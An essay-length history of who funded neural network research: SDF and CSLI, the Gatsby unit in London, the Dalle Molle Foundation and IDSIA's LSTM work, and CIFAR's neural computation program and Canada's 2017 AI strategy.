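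Weischedel (1983) published an outline of the program in *The FINITE STRING Newsletter*. Seventeen senior researchers from Stanford, the research institute SRI International, Xerox and Fairchild planned sixteen projects. One was about how listeners work out what a pronoun refers to. Another was about sentences such as "John thinks that...", where the truth of the whole sentence does not depend simply on the truth of the clause after "that". A third aimed to design computer languages using principles from the study of human language. The group believed that a theory of language needed solid logical and mathematical foundations, so its work was much closer to symbolic AI than to neural networks.

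Today's language models learned from huge amounts of text by backpropagation and owe little to this kind of theory. If the measure is influence on those models, SDF got far more from Hinton and the San Diego group than from its largest known grant. But CSLI's researchers wanted to explain meaning, so it would be unfair to judge them by that measure. According to CSLI's *Center for the Study of Language and Information*, the center stayed open until 2025, 37 years after SDF closed.

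The share of SDF's money that went to CSLI is hard to work out. SNAC's *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.)* (2016), an entry in an online catalog of archives, reports more than $11 million of research funding in the first year and commitments of $25 million over the next five. Those figures add up to about $36 million, well short of the $60 million from the sale, so they are probably incomplete. The language program received between a quarter and two-fifths of the money, depending on which total is right.

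### Gatsby's unit in London

By 1998 neural networks were losing ground to support vector machines, and Hinton's main Canadian research grant paid C$82,500 a year. That January the Gatsby Foundation, a charity set up by David Sainsbury of the British supermarket family, announced £10 million over ten years for a new unit at University College London. Hinde (1998), in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets*, reported that the unit had already recruited Hinton as its head, along with Peter Dayan, Zoubin Ghahramani and Zhaoping Li.

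The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's official aim was to model how the brain computes. As in San Diego, studying minds and brains was a respectable reason to work on neural networks when computer scientists had lost interest in them. Times Higher Education said the unit would employ 100 scientists, but in 2005 it had 26 people, including twelve students and three support staff, according to neuroinf.pl's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*.

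In London, Hinton found a much faster way to train Boltzmann machines. He used a simplified version with no connections between units in the same layer. Instead of waiting for the free-running phase to settle, he started the network from a real example, ran it for a step or so, and compared the result with the example. This procedure, contrastive divergence, is an approximation, but it works well enough. Hinton published it in 2002. In 2006 he and two colleagues used it to train a network of many layers, one layer at a time, and their paper helped start the revival of neural networks. Researchers later found that backpropagation alone could train deep networks, so the method is now mostly of historical interest.

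Hinton stayed for only three years. He returned to Toronto in October 2001 and later started a neural computation program there with Canadian money. Gatsby had committed its money to the unit, so his departure did not end the funding. Dayan became director, and Maneesh Sahani holds the post now. The foundation pays for researchers, facilities, technical staff and overheads together, so staff don't have to win a separate grant for each piece of work. Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Neuroscience* compares this approach to the foundation's support for a plant science laboratory in Norwich.

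This support is open-ended but conditional, and reviewers assess the unit every five years. According to the Gatsby Charitable Foundation's page *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, the unit passed its fourth review in 2021 and has about 50 researchers, students and support staff. A fifth review is due about now.

Gatsby, like ONR, has consistently funded research on a question rather than on neural networks as such. For example, one of the unit's professors works on kernel methods, which include the support vector machine.

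### When the money ended

Hinton moved to a psychology laboratory in Cambridge, England, when Sloan's support for his visit ran out in September 1980. The collaboration survived because Rumelhart and McClelland had university posts and grants of their own, and Hinton was able to come back in 1982. A short program can start something that lasts if some of the people it brings together have secure jobs.

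SDF gave its researchers a long warning. In 1984, with half its resources committed, the board stopped encouraging new proposals to concentrate on existing projects and closely related ones. In 1986 it set the closing date as June 30, 1988. Some grants would run beyond that date, so the trustees gave RAND about $7 million to administer them and expected the last to finish in 1993. SDF also eased Hinton's move to other funders. His main grant expired at the end of September 1985, and an ONR grant began on January 1, 1986. SDF paid him $47,503 to continue his work on Boltzmann machines for the three months in between. A small bridging grant like this can keep a research team together, but most funders with fixed application deadlines would struggle to make one.

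The trustees wanted the foundation to be short-lived because they thought their money would have more impact if they didn't spread it thinly over many years. Arithmetic supports them for the language program. At a 5% payout rate, a $60 million endowment yields $3 million a year for all eight areas, and CSLI alone needed about $3.75 million a year. The argument is much weaker for neural networks. Hinton's first grant cost about $154,000 a year, roughly a twentieth of what a permanent SDF could have spent, so a permanent foundation could have funded him in 1982 and still had money for neural networks in 1998.

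SDF also closed at a lucky time. In 1988 neural networks were in fashion and DARPA was about to spend $33 million on them, so researchers who lost SDF's support could turn to another funder. If SDF had closed ten years later, they would have lost its support just as most of the field was turning to other methods. A foundation that closes on a set date helps its researchers after it closes only if another funder is interested by then, and SDF's trustees had to set the date before they could know whether one would be.

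SDF also closed too early to see its results. Toward the end, the trustees tried to measure the foundation's influence by holding symposia reviewing each of its eight areas. They gave up on covering all eight after consulting researchers, one of whom said computational linguistics was too new for a retrospective. The decisive evidence for neural networks came in 2012, 24 years after the foundation closed.

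Gatsby has had to decide several times whether to keep funding the unit. The first ten years of funding were due to end in 2008, during the financial crisis. According to David Sainsbury's *Neuroscience*, the trustees had decided a year earlier to expand by linking the unit to experimental research. They did this in partnership with the Wellcome Trust, a much larger medical charity, and the unit moved into the new Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in 2015. This is the best evidence from the three foundations that a private funder can keep paying through a crash. It is not conclusive, because a unit can stay open on a smaller budget and Gatsby had made its plans before the worst of the crisis.

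## The Dalle Molle Foundation, IDSIA and the LSTM network

Between 1972 and 1991, the Italian industrialist Angelo Dalle Molle's foundation created four research institutes in Switzerland, three of them for artificial intelligence. Those three later passed largely to universities and public bodies, whereas Gatsby has spent 28 years funding the one research unit it founded. Researchers at one of the three, IDSIA in Lugano, did much of the work on long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network design that can keep information over long sequences. By 2017 LSTM was running on more than a billion phones. Although the institute carries Dalle Molle's name, the LSTM researchers thanked other funders in their publications.

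### An industrialist's institutes

Dalle Molle was interested in computers long before most businessmen. His nephew, quoted in USI (2023), a report by the university in Lugano (Università della Svizzera italiana) on IDSIA's 35th anniversary, recalled that Dalle Molle was already imagining car sharing in the late 1960s at his villa on the river Brenta. He soon spent a billion lire on bringing computers into the family business. Carlo Lepori, a former director of IDSIA, recalled that Dalle Molle wanted machines to understand people, so that people would not have to speak to machines in binary code.

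Dalle Molle therefore began with language. He led a study group in Italy on communication and linguistics, and he wanted an institute to explore how computers could handle meaning. According to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Foundation*, Ferruccio Bolla, a politician from the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino, persuaded him to put it in Switzerland, which has four official languages. In 1971 he created the Dalle Molle Foundation for Linguistic Studies in Lugano.

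The first institute, ISSCO, opened in 1972 to work on machine translation. It moved to Geneva four years later and joined the university's school for translators. Idiap, which studies computer vision and speech, opened in Martigny in 1991. The foundation set it up with the town, the canton of Valais, the federal authorities and the technical university in Lausanne. Idiap became a separate foundation in November 1996. The Dalle Molle Foundation's *The Institutes* lists Idiap's new founders as the town, the canton, two universities and the telecommunications company Swisscom. The fourth institute, Mediplant, studies medicinal plants.

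The Dalle Molle Foundation's profile of its founder, *Angello Dalle Molle*, dates IDSIA to 1987, but the foundation's page on the institutes gives 1988, as does the university. IDSIA's first researchers studied knowledge representation, a classic problem of symbolic AI that involves finding ways to store facts about the world so that a computer can reason with them. Dalle Molle was backing artificial intelligence in general, and nothing in the institute's original purpose favored neural networks.

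He also wanted research to be free from the "bureaucratic ties of university institutions", as USI puts it, but all three AI institutes now have formal ties to a university. ISSCO made the move after only four years because, according to the foundation, it would benefit from a university environment. Independence helped an institute start quickly, but a university could offer students and a more secure income.

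### The plan to close IDSIA

IDSIA grew out of earlier work by professors at a local technical college and a regional computing association. It depended on public money from the beginning, and USI describes "significant public funding" in the early years alongside the foundation's contribution. This exposed IDSIA to local politics in a way that the Gatsby unit never was, because the canton could decide that the institute was a waste of money.

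In 1993 the canton of Ticino nearly closed IDSIA, which had a good name in the rest of Switzerland but a poor one at home. Giuseppe Buffi, the canton's education minister, asked Mauro Martinoni, the official in charge of planning a university, to visit the institute. "The idea was to close it down," Martinoni said at the anniversary. But after meeting Lepori and Luca Maria Gambardella, two of the institute's leaders, he thought it had a future.

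The university plan probably mattered as much as the good impression. A canton about to create a university from nothing had a use for a research group with a national reputation. Martinoni said that IDSIA, which had seemed like a "foundling", gained its final recognition about ten years after its founding, when the canton set up its university institutions. Two of them, USI and the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Southern Switzerland (SUPSI), now share it. SUPSI dates the double affiliation to 2000. By 2023 IDSIA had a staff of 130.

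Martinoni was speaking at an anniversary party thirty years later, about an episode that reflects well on him. He didn't explain why IDSIA's local reputation was so bad. Still, a guest at IDSIA's anniversary has little reason to invent a plan to close it, so the threat was probably real. None of the speakers USI quotes mentioned the foundation providing extra money. They credited the researchers, the officials and the new university.

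If the canton had gone ahead, IDSIA would have closed about two years before Jürgen Schmidhuber started work there. USI's list of his funded projects, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, begins in 1995. He had previously led a neural network group at the Technical University of Munich, and he brought the idea behind LSTM with him from there.

### Why recurrent networks forgot

A recurrent network has connections that lead back to its own units, so its response to one input can depend on earlier ones. This suits it to speech and text, where the meaning of a word may depend on something said much earlier. In principle the network can retain information indefinitely, but the recurrent networks of the 1980s learned to use only the last few inputs.

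The problem was in the training. Backpropagation carries the error signal back through a recurrent network's time steps and multiplies it by a factor at each one. If the factor is 0.9, the signal after 100 steps is about 0.00003 of its original size, and the network learns almost nothing from an input that came 100 steps before the error. If the factor is 1.1, the signal becomes nearly 14,000 times larger and training becomes unstable.

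Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis at Munich, and *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) summarizes the analysis. The factor is the connection's weight multiplied by the slope of the unit's response curve, which shows how strongly the unit reacts to a small change in its input. For the standard unit of the time, the slope was never more than 0.25. A connection with a weight of 1 therefore shrinks the error to a quarter or less at every step, and after ten steps less than a millionth remains. Bigger weights don't solve the problem, because they push the unit toward the flat ends of its curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. Speeding up the learning doesn't help either, because it magnifies the corrections for recent and distant inputs in the same proportion.

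LSTM avoids this with a unit for which the factor is exactly 1. The unit responds linearly with a slope of 1, and it connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1. An error signal inside it can travel back 1,000 steps without changing size.

Such a unit is a poor memory when left on its own. The same incoming weight has to let in the one input worth remembering and keep out the hundreds that follow. The same outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value when the network needs it and stay out of the way until then. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added two gates, which are extra units with values between 0 and 1. If *s* is the content of the memory cell, then at each time step *t*

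*s*(*t*) = *s*(*t* − 1) + (input gate) × (new input)

and the cell sends out its content multiplied by the output gate. While the input gate is at 0, the content stays the same for as long as necessary. The network learns when to open and close both gates, in the same way that it learns its other weights.

In one of their tests, a network read a long list of random numbers, two of them marked, and had to give the sum of the marked pair at the end. A network with only 93 weights learned to do this for lists of 1,000 numbers or more, with at least 500 steps between the second marked number and the answer. It needed about 850,000 practice lists on average, and then got about one in 2,560 new lists wrong. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber knew of no other method for training recurrent networks that could solve the problem.

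Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also acknowledged LSTM's limits. If two inputs were far apart in the sequence, the efficient version of LSTM would struggle to detect when exactly one of them was on, a task that a single-layer perceptron can't do. Remembering only one of the inputs doesn't reduce the error, so the network has no easier first step to learn.

### Rejection and slow uptake

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote up LSTM as a Munich technical report in 1995. Schmidhuber's online history *Deep Learning* (2019, updated as recently as 2026) refers to a "first failure to pass peer review" in 1995. The 1997 paper's thanks to anonymous referees for comments on the 1995 version are consistent with this. The setback was short, since LSTM was on the 1996 program of NIPS, the main neural network conference, and the journal Neural Computation published the full paper in 1997.

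In their conference paper *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that many of the tests other researchers used to demonstrate their methods were trivial. In one test, the network reads a long noisy sequence and has to remember whether the first number was +1 or −1. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and two colleagues had compared six training methods on it, and the best needed 6,400 attempts. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber repeatedly picked all the weights at random until a network worked, which took 718 attempts on average, on much longer sequences. They acknowledged Bengio's point that random guessing could do worse with other kinds of noise or input.

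Their tests were artificial too. The 1997 paper contains no real speech, text or music, only a promise to try such data next. Eight years later, in the abstract of a grant described in USI's *Long Short Term Memory*, Schmidhuber wrote that the group had previously concentrated on artificial tasks and had now started on real data such as speech. An engineer who built speech recognizers in 2000 had little evidence that LSTM would be useful. Slow computers and the general loss of interest in neural networks made matters worse. Schmidhuber says that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper before LSTM could take over translation.

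Meanwhile, the group kept improving the design. Around 1999 Felix Gers, one of Schmidhuber's students, added a "forget gate" that lets a memory cell clear its contents. Engineers still use this version. Another student, Alex Graves, addressed a problem in speech and handwriting recognition. Training data usually pairs a recording with its transcript but doesn't mark which instant of sound belongs to which letter, so earlier neural systems needed a second, statistical model to match them. In 2006 Graves and his colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a method that trains the network directly on recordings and transcripts and works out the matching during training. Graves (2008) reports in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* that LSTM with this method outperformed the standard statistical models on several speech and handwriting tests, often by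 a wide margin.

In 2009 the combination won three international handwriting competitions, for French, Arabic and Farsi. By Schmidhuber's account, these were the first contests that any recurrent network had won, and they brought a rush of interest from industry. USI's *A new ERC Grant for research in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same claim, but USI employs Schmidhuber, so it is hardly an independent source. Google began using LSTM for speech recognition on Android phones in 2015. Google Translate switched to it in 2016 and Facebook's translation service in 2017, and Apple and Amazon also used it. According to Schmidhuber, LSTM accounted for more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centers used to run neural networks in 2016.

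LSTM was the leading method in language processing for a fairly short time. In the late 2010s researchers began replacing it with the transformer, a design without recurrent connections that now underlies chatbots. A funder who had backed Hochreiter in 1991 would have waited 24 years for the first mass-market product, then seen the transformer overtake LSTM within about five years.

### The dispute over credit

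Much of this history comes from Schmidhuber, who has argued for years that other people get the credit for his group's work. He writes that in 1990 and 1991 his laboratory in Munich laid the foundations for transformers, for the pre-training of deep networks and for generative adversarial networks, which create realistic images by training two networks against each other. When Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, he published a critique of the award.

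One of Schmidhuber's complaints is that Bengio went on citing only his own 1994 paper for the vanishing error signal, even after co-writing an article with Hochreiter's side. Bengio wrote that paper with two colleagues, and Schmidhuber is right that Hochreiter came first, with a similar analysis in his thesis three years earlier. But in 1996 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber themselves called Bengio's work an "independent, essentially identical analysis", and it would have been easy to overlook an unpublished student thesis in German. The 2015 review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton does cite both the thesis and the 1994 paper for the problem, and the 1997 paper for LSTM.

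Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, also points out that DanNet, a network that his postdoctoral researcher Dan Cireșan developed at IDSIA, won four computer vision contests in 2011 and 2012, before AlexNet's famous victory. In one of them it misread 0.56% of traffic signs, against 1.16% for the average person. This doesn't contradict the usual story about AlexNet, because AlexNet won the contest that most computer vision researchers were watching.

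Hinton answered some of the criticism on Reddit in 2020. He wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, only to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, and he accused Schmidhuber of trying to discredit rivals. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) had also rejected a comparison with one of Schmidhuber's methods from 1991, on the grounds that the older method was not a pure contest between two networks, a description Schmidhuber disputes.

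These quarrels are mostly about how much a later idea owes to a similar earlier one, and reasonable people can disagree about that. LSTM itself is not in dispute. Neither is the claim that neural networks were unpopular when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were developing it, since LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe the period in much the same way. Schmidhuber is least reliable on how original his work was compared with other people's, which matters little to a reader who only wants to know who paid for LSTM.

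### Who paid for LSTM

The 1996 and 1997 papers name only one funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), Germany's main public agency for academic research. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thank it for grant SCHM 942/3-1 and do not mention the Dalle Molle Foundation.

After that the money came mostly from the Swiss National Science Foundation, the DFG's Swiss counterpart, which is publicly funded despite its name. It gave Schmidhuber a three-year grant for LSTM that started in October 1997, according to USI's *LSTM*. He led further projects on LSTM or recurrent networks that began in 2001, 2003, 2005, 2006, 2009 and 2012, and the foundation definitely funded those of 2005 and 2009. Graves lists three of its grants in his thesis. So the decisive steps toward the handwriting contests, including the method for training on unaligned transcripts, relied on Swiss public money.

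In acknowledgments, researchers normally list the grants for a project and leave out whoever pays for the building and the permanent salaries. Schmidhuber gives a fuller account, saying that his team developed LSTM with "basic funding" from the Technical University of Munich and from IDSIA, which was still private at the time, as well as public grants from Switzerland, Germany and the European Union. The Dalle Molle Foundation presumably provided some of IDSIA's basic funding, but the amount is uncertain because the institute also received public money.

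The foundation therefore deserves credit for creating IDSIA and helping to keep it going until the canton adopted it. It gave Schmidhuber somewhere to work in the mid-1990s. IDSIA had begun with knowledge representation, but Gambardella says it always enjoyed "full scientific autonomy", and it was free to take on neural networks when they were going out of fashion. This support was valuable, but it would be wrong to call the foundation the funder that kept LSTM alive, because it did not pay for the thesis that identified the problem LSTM was designed to solve, and the known project grants for solving it came from public agencies.

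The Dalle Molle Foundation was not obviously patient or counter-cyclical. It was a fairly small private donor, but it left behind three AI institutes that are still open because it was good at starting institutes and persuading public authorities to share the cost. But this approach meant that IDSIA's survival in 1993 depended on one official's visit.

The Swiss National Science Foundation can more fairly be called patient, even though it never promised Schmidhuber more than a few years of funding at a time. He had to keep reapplying, and expert panels might easily have lost interest in recurrent networks around 2000. He thanks four people whose favorable reviews helped him win Swiss grants. One was Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, so at least one reviewer did not share the prevailing doubts about neural networks.

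The Swiss agency also kept paying during the worst global downturn since the 1930s. The three-year grant described in USI's *Supervised recurrent networks 2* began in April 2009. A single grant can't show whether the agency's total spending rose or fell, but the researchers who won the handwriting contests that year did not have to stop for lack of money.

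## CIFAR's neural computation program of 2004

Switzerland's science agency funded the LSTM researchers one project at a time, whereas the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded regular meetings of researchers from many universities and left other funders to pay for their laboratories. In 2004 it took on a group of neural network researchers led by Geoffrey Hinton, at a reported cost of about C$10 million over ten years. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, belonged to the group. Admirers have since described CIFAR as almost the only organization backing neural networks at the time.

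### An institute without laboratories

John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, began campaigning for a Canadian institute of advanced research in 1978. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he wanted it to support basic research across the humanities and the sciences. The institute opened in 1982. It has no research buildings, and its members stay at their own universities. CIFAR groups them into programs, each devoted to one large question.

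Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that has funded CIFAR since 1987, has to evaluate it every five years. According to ISED (2017), each CIFAR program runs for at least five years. CIFAR then picks a panel of distinguished outside researchers to review the program, and may renew it for another five. A council of senior academics advises CIFAR's president on which programs to start and renew, and the board of directors, which includes business people, has to approve them.

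Members receive a stipend and their travel costs. They usually meet two or three times a year to present unpublished or unfinished work for criticism (Mann, 2019, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*). Most programs are renewed at least once, and one on gravity has run since 1986. CIFAR also gives members small grants for risky joint projects. It made 161 of these between 2016 and 2021, averaging about C$48,000 each.

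Most of the money for the research comes from other funders. Canada's three federal research councils, which pay for salaries and equipment, had a combined budget of C$3.6 billion in 2020–21, about 100 times CIFAR's (ISED 2022). Of the 58 program members at Canadian institutions who answered ISED's survey, 51 also had council funding. This arrangement keeps CIFAR's running costs low. Administration took about 12% of its spending, excluding the national AI strategy it manages, while three comparable institutes with their own buildings spent more than 20%.

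### The program that brought Hinton to Canada

CIFAR's first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, began in 1983. *It's only impossible until it's not*, CIFAR's timeline of its first forty years, lists the early donors as a winery, the Toronto philanthropists Walter and Duncan Gordon, and Spar Aerospace. Ontario's government also contributed, as did the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

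CIFAR's timeline puts Hinton in the first cohort, but he was at Carnegie Mellon until 1987, and according to CIFAR's other accounts he joined that year. In 2019 Hinton said that without CIFAR he would "never have moved here", but he later told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship", which let him pursue his research alongside his teaching in Toronto. The 2019 statement was part of a public protest against a cut to CIFAR's budget, so the milder 2025 one is safer to rely on.

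CIFAR says this program's main contributions were in computer vision and in knowledge representation, which belongs to symbolic AI. In 1987 it also helped set up Precarn, a network that connected university researchers with companies. The program was not a neural network program, and Hinton was an unusual member. He was still defending his minority view in 1992, when he predicted in Scientific American that research on learning in artificial networks would eventually arrive at the methods evolution had found.

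The program ended after roughly a decade. CIFAR's histories don't give a reason, and the closure may have been routine, because an institute that reviews its programs every five years has to close some to start others. The program also covered robotics, vision and symbolic AI, so its closure doesn't show that CIFAR had lost confidence in neural networks in particular. Still, it seems to have left CIFAR without an AI program in the late 1990s, when support vector machines were becoming dominant and Hinton left for the Gatsby unit in London. CIFAR's president said in 2024 that it had supported Hinton's work "over the decades", which is true, though there was a gap of about ten years between the two AI programs.

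### A hotel meeting in Vancouver

Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001 and soon approached CIFAR about a new program. He developed the proposal with Bengio, the Toronto computer scientist David Fleet and others. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, quotes the program's aims, which were to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and then to build machines that learn in a similar way. The program was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, a name that would have suited a neuroscience department. Neural network research was again part of a project about the brain, as it had been in San Diego and at Gatsby.

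The proposal went to Mel Silverman, who recommended new programs to CIFAR. He met about 15 of the researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, at the Metropolitan Hotel in Vancouver. Most computer scientists at the time thought the way to make a computer do something was to program it, not to let it learn. One of the group admitted to Silverman that they were "kind of weird", and said that if CIFAR wanted a high-risk, adventurous group, this was it. Silverman recalled in 2016 that he had replied that this sounded cool.

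Silverman was a physician who thought his profession tended to question authority. CIFAR's president, Chaviva Hošek, was a former professor of English literature who had directed policy in the prime minister's office. Neither had a stake in the dispute over neural networks and rival methods, whereas a panel of machine-learning experts would have had one and in 2004 would probably have rejected the proposal.

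As an outsider, Silverman was impressed partly by how the others went quiet and listened reverently when Hinton spoke. That was weak evidence, since cranks can have reverent followers too. Hinton's record made the choice reasonable. He had co-written the 1986 paper on backpropagation, led the Gatsby unit and already held one CIFAR fellowship, so the institute knew him well. His collaborators had also convinced people in several disciplines of their ability. Silverman told the story after neural networks had succeeded, which probably makes the decision sound riskier than it was.

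### What C$10 million bought

The C$10 million figure comes from press coverage of Silverman's account in 2016, which gave it as approximate. Federal accounts show that it is plausible. According to ISED, CIFAR spent C$5.5 million from 2016 to 2021 on the same program, by then called Learning in Machines and Brains. That is about C$950,000 a year, allowing for a final accounting period of only nine months. Staff and other support shared between programs would add about a third. The program was not the same size in 2016 as in 2004, so the later accounts confirm only the scale of the earlier budget.

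C$1 million a year, shared among 15 people, is about C$67,000 each, including travel and meetings. Hinton's main Canadian research grant in 1998 was larger. Gatsby's initial £10 million for its London unit, also meant to last ten years, was worth more than twice CIFAR's C$10 million at the exchange rates of the time.

CIFAR could run the program on a small budget because its members already had university jobs. At an assumed C$100,000 each, the 15 members' salaries would have totaled C$1.5 million a year, 1.5 times what CIFAR spent on the whole program. Research councils and other funders paid for students and computers. CIFAR could therefore spend its money on meetings, which most funders neglect, where scattered specialists criticized one another's unfinished work in person several times a year.

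This is useful in any field, and probably more useful in an unpopular one. At an ordinary conference in 2004, a neural network researcher had to persuade the audience that the whole approach made sense, whereas the others at a CIFAR meeting accepted that and could discuss why a particular network had failed to learn. In a CIFAR (2025) video featuring Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the speakers credit the brainstorming at these meetings and say that ideas come from a collision of viewpoints. Such a group risks talking only to itself, but the biologists, psychologists and outside reviewers helped reduce that risk.

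The program also paid to train newcomers. In 2005 it held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 students chosen by competition. Hinton had led a similar school in San Diego. Sandusky reports that more than 2,700 people have attended the program's summer schools since, and in 2020 some 1,200 applicants from 75 countries competed for 300 places.

A stipend of this size cannot replace a salary, so the meetings could continue only while universities employed neural network researchers. In ISED's survey of members from 2016 to 2021, about a quarter said their research would not have happened without CIFAR. Most of the others said it might have gone ahead, but that its scope, quality or timing would have suffered. 69% said that belonging to CIFAR had a moderate or major influence on their ability to win other funding. Only 30% of the people ISED contacted replied, and those who did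 had reason to speak well of a funder, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### The renewals

Hinton led the program until 2014. CIFAR renewed it in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025, according to the program's web page, *Learning in Machines & Brains*.

CIFAR's first renewal of the program, in 2008, is the best evidence of its patience. By then the group had new training methods and some good papers, but neural networks had not yet won the contests that convinced the rest of the field. A funder that wanted practical results within four years would have had good reason to stop. CIFAR also renewed the program during a recession, although the date alone doesn't show whether the budget rose or fell.

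CIFAR has funded the program for 22 years, but this was a contrarian choice for only about the first eight. Its later funding decisions were much easier. By 2014 Hinton was working for Google and LeCun for Facebook, and no reviewer could call the subject a fringe interest. One of the two current directors works at Google DeepMind, and the fellows include a researcher at Anthropic. The Sloan Foundation, which had paid for Hinton's visit to San Diego in 1978, gave the program US$475,000 in 2020 for research on causality.

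### Results from 2006 to 2012

CIFAR's page on the program lists five selected papers. The earliest is the 2006 paper in which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a deep network one layer at a time. Until then, backpropagation starting from random weights had usually performed badly in deep networks. Each new layer learned, without labels, from the outputs of the layer below, and the researchers adjusted all the weights together only after the stack was complete.

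In the second paper, published the same year, Bengio and three colleagues tried the recipe with a different kind of layer and found that it still worked, mainly because it gave the later training a better starting point. Within months, one member of the group had tested and extended another's idea, which is what CIFAR's meetings were for. Bengio might have read the first paper and done the same without CIFAR, but the case for CIFAR's influence is stronger here than anywhere else on the list.

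The 2006 method, however, relied on contrastive divergence, which Hinton had developed with Gatsby's money. A 2013 paper on the list applied recurrent networks to speech, and its first author, Alex Graves, built on LSTM work he had done in Lugano with Swiss public money. CIFAR deserves credit for bringing these lines of work together, but it should share the credit for the results.

The CIFAR-10 dataset of 2009 has a clearer connection, since it is named after the institute. It contains 60,000 small color photographs, which researchers around the world used to compare image recognition methods. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky was its main compiler and went on to build AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. AlexNet is therefore linked to CIFAR through Hinton and his students, but this doesn't show that CIFAR paid for the network.

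Other claims link results to CIFAR more loosely. CIFAR's timeline includes Google's use of LeCun's convolutional networks to blur faces and license plates in Street View in 2010. The timeline correctly describes LeCun as a CIFAR researcher, but he had developed these networks long before the program existed. ISED acknowledged in 2017 that results are generally hard to attribute to CIFAR. Most projects that CIFAR supports have other funders too, and members often achieve their results in their main jobs, which someone else pays for.

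### Was CIFAR the only backer?

Other organizations were also funding neural network research, so it is not literally true that CIFAR was "pretty much the only organization at the time" to back it, as the 2016 coverage that gave the C$10 million figure put it. Hinton also had support from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, one of the three federal councils. Gatsby had been paying for its London unit since 1998, the Swiss National Science Foundation was funding work on LSTM, and the US Office of Naval Research still had a program in computational neuroscience. The members' universities were probably spending more on their salaries than CIFAR was spending on the program.

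The claim that CIFAR kept neural network research alive probably survives because people tell the history through a few researchers. ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* (2015) quotes a Toronto Star article saying that anyone in machine learning, asked what kept the research alive, would probably name Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or all three. All three joined the CIFAR program, so it's easy to credit CIFAR. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Canadian think tank, spreads the credit more widely. It says AI has deep roots in Canada but adds that "every success has many mothers", and it mentions LeCun's position in New York, the American reinforcement learning researcher Andrew Barto, and the view of many that Schmidhuber has received too little credit.

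Of the funders described so far, only CIFAR paid in 2004 for a standing international group to develop neural networks as a way for machines to learn. Gatsby put its researchers in one building, the Swiss agency funded one team, and ONR's program was about brains in general. A Canadian professor with a modest federal grant could keep working on an unpopular method, but it was harder to meet regularly with the few others who took it seriously. CIFAR paid for those meetings.

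### The national AI strategy of 2017

In 2017 the federal government gave CIFAR C$125 million to run the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy. Hinton was among the researchers who had advised on it the year before. Most of the money pays for research chairs, five-year awards that bring AI researchers to Canada or persuade them to stay. The chairs work with three institutes, Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, about half recruited to Canada and half retained.

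About 93% of the C$125 million went to the three institutes, and CIFAR kept the other 7%, about C$8.75 million, for coordination and its work on AI and society. This share was nearly as much as the 2004 program reportedly cost over ten years.

This money came when AI was already fashionable, much as DARPA's did in 1988. By January 2020, 27 countries and the European Union had AI strategies. Because of the earlier program, Canada had well-known researchers to build institutes around in 2017. People who ran or benefited from the strategy told ISED that the presence of Hinton, Bengio and Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher at the University of Alberta, helped to attract others. In ISED's survey, 42% of the chairs said they had considered similar posts abroad.

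The strategy also made CIFAR much larger and tied it more closely to the federal government. Between 2016 and 2021, 35% of its income came from the strategy and another 20% from federal funding for its older programs.

### Ontario's cut of 2019

CIFAR promises its researchers five years of support, but it has to raise the money from funders who can change their minds sooner. In 2018 Ontario's Liberal government agreed to give it C$4 million a year for five years, almost a fifth of the roughly C$21 million a year that CIFAR spent on everything except the national strategy. The Liberals lost power that year. In May 2019 the new Conservative government canceled the agreement after one payment, and CIFAR lost the other C$16 million, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario cuts funding to AI institutes* (2019). A ministry spokesperson blamed a C$15 billion deficit and said the province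 had to "get our fiscal house in order".

The Vector Institute lost C$20 million at the same time. Times Higher Education's *Ontario ends funding for artificial intelligence institute* (2019) describes this as an annual sum. Canadian Healthcare Technology gives a more detailed account, which is probably right, that the C$20 million was the unpaid part of a C$30 million program to train more AI graduates. The province also stopped funding the think tank that had just advised it to keep supporting AI research, and the think tank closed.

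Ontario's new government cut CIFAR's funding when the province was not in a recession, only weeks after Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had won the Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio both protested publicly. But CIFAR's part in the award dated back fifteen years and brought the new government no credit. Hinton told Do that politicians want something they can claim credit for, which is difficult when research takes many years to produce results.

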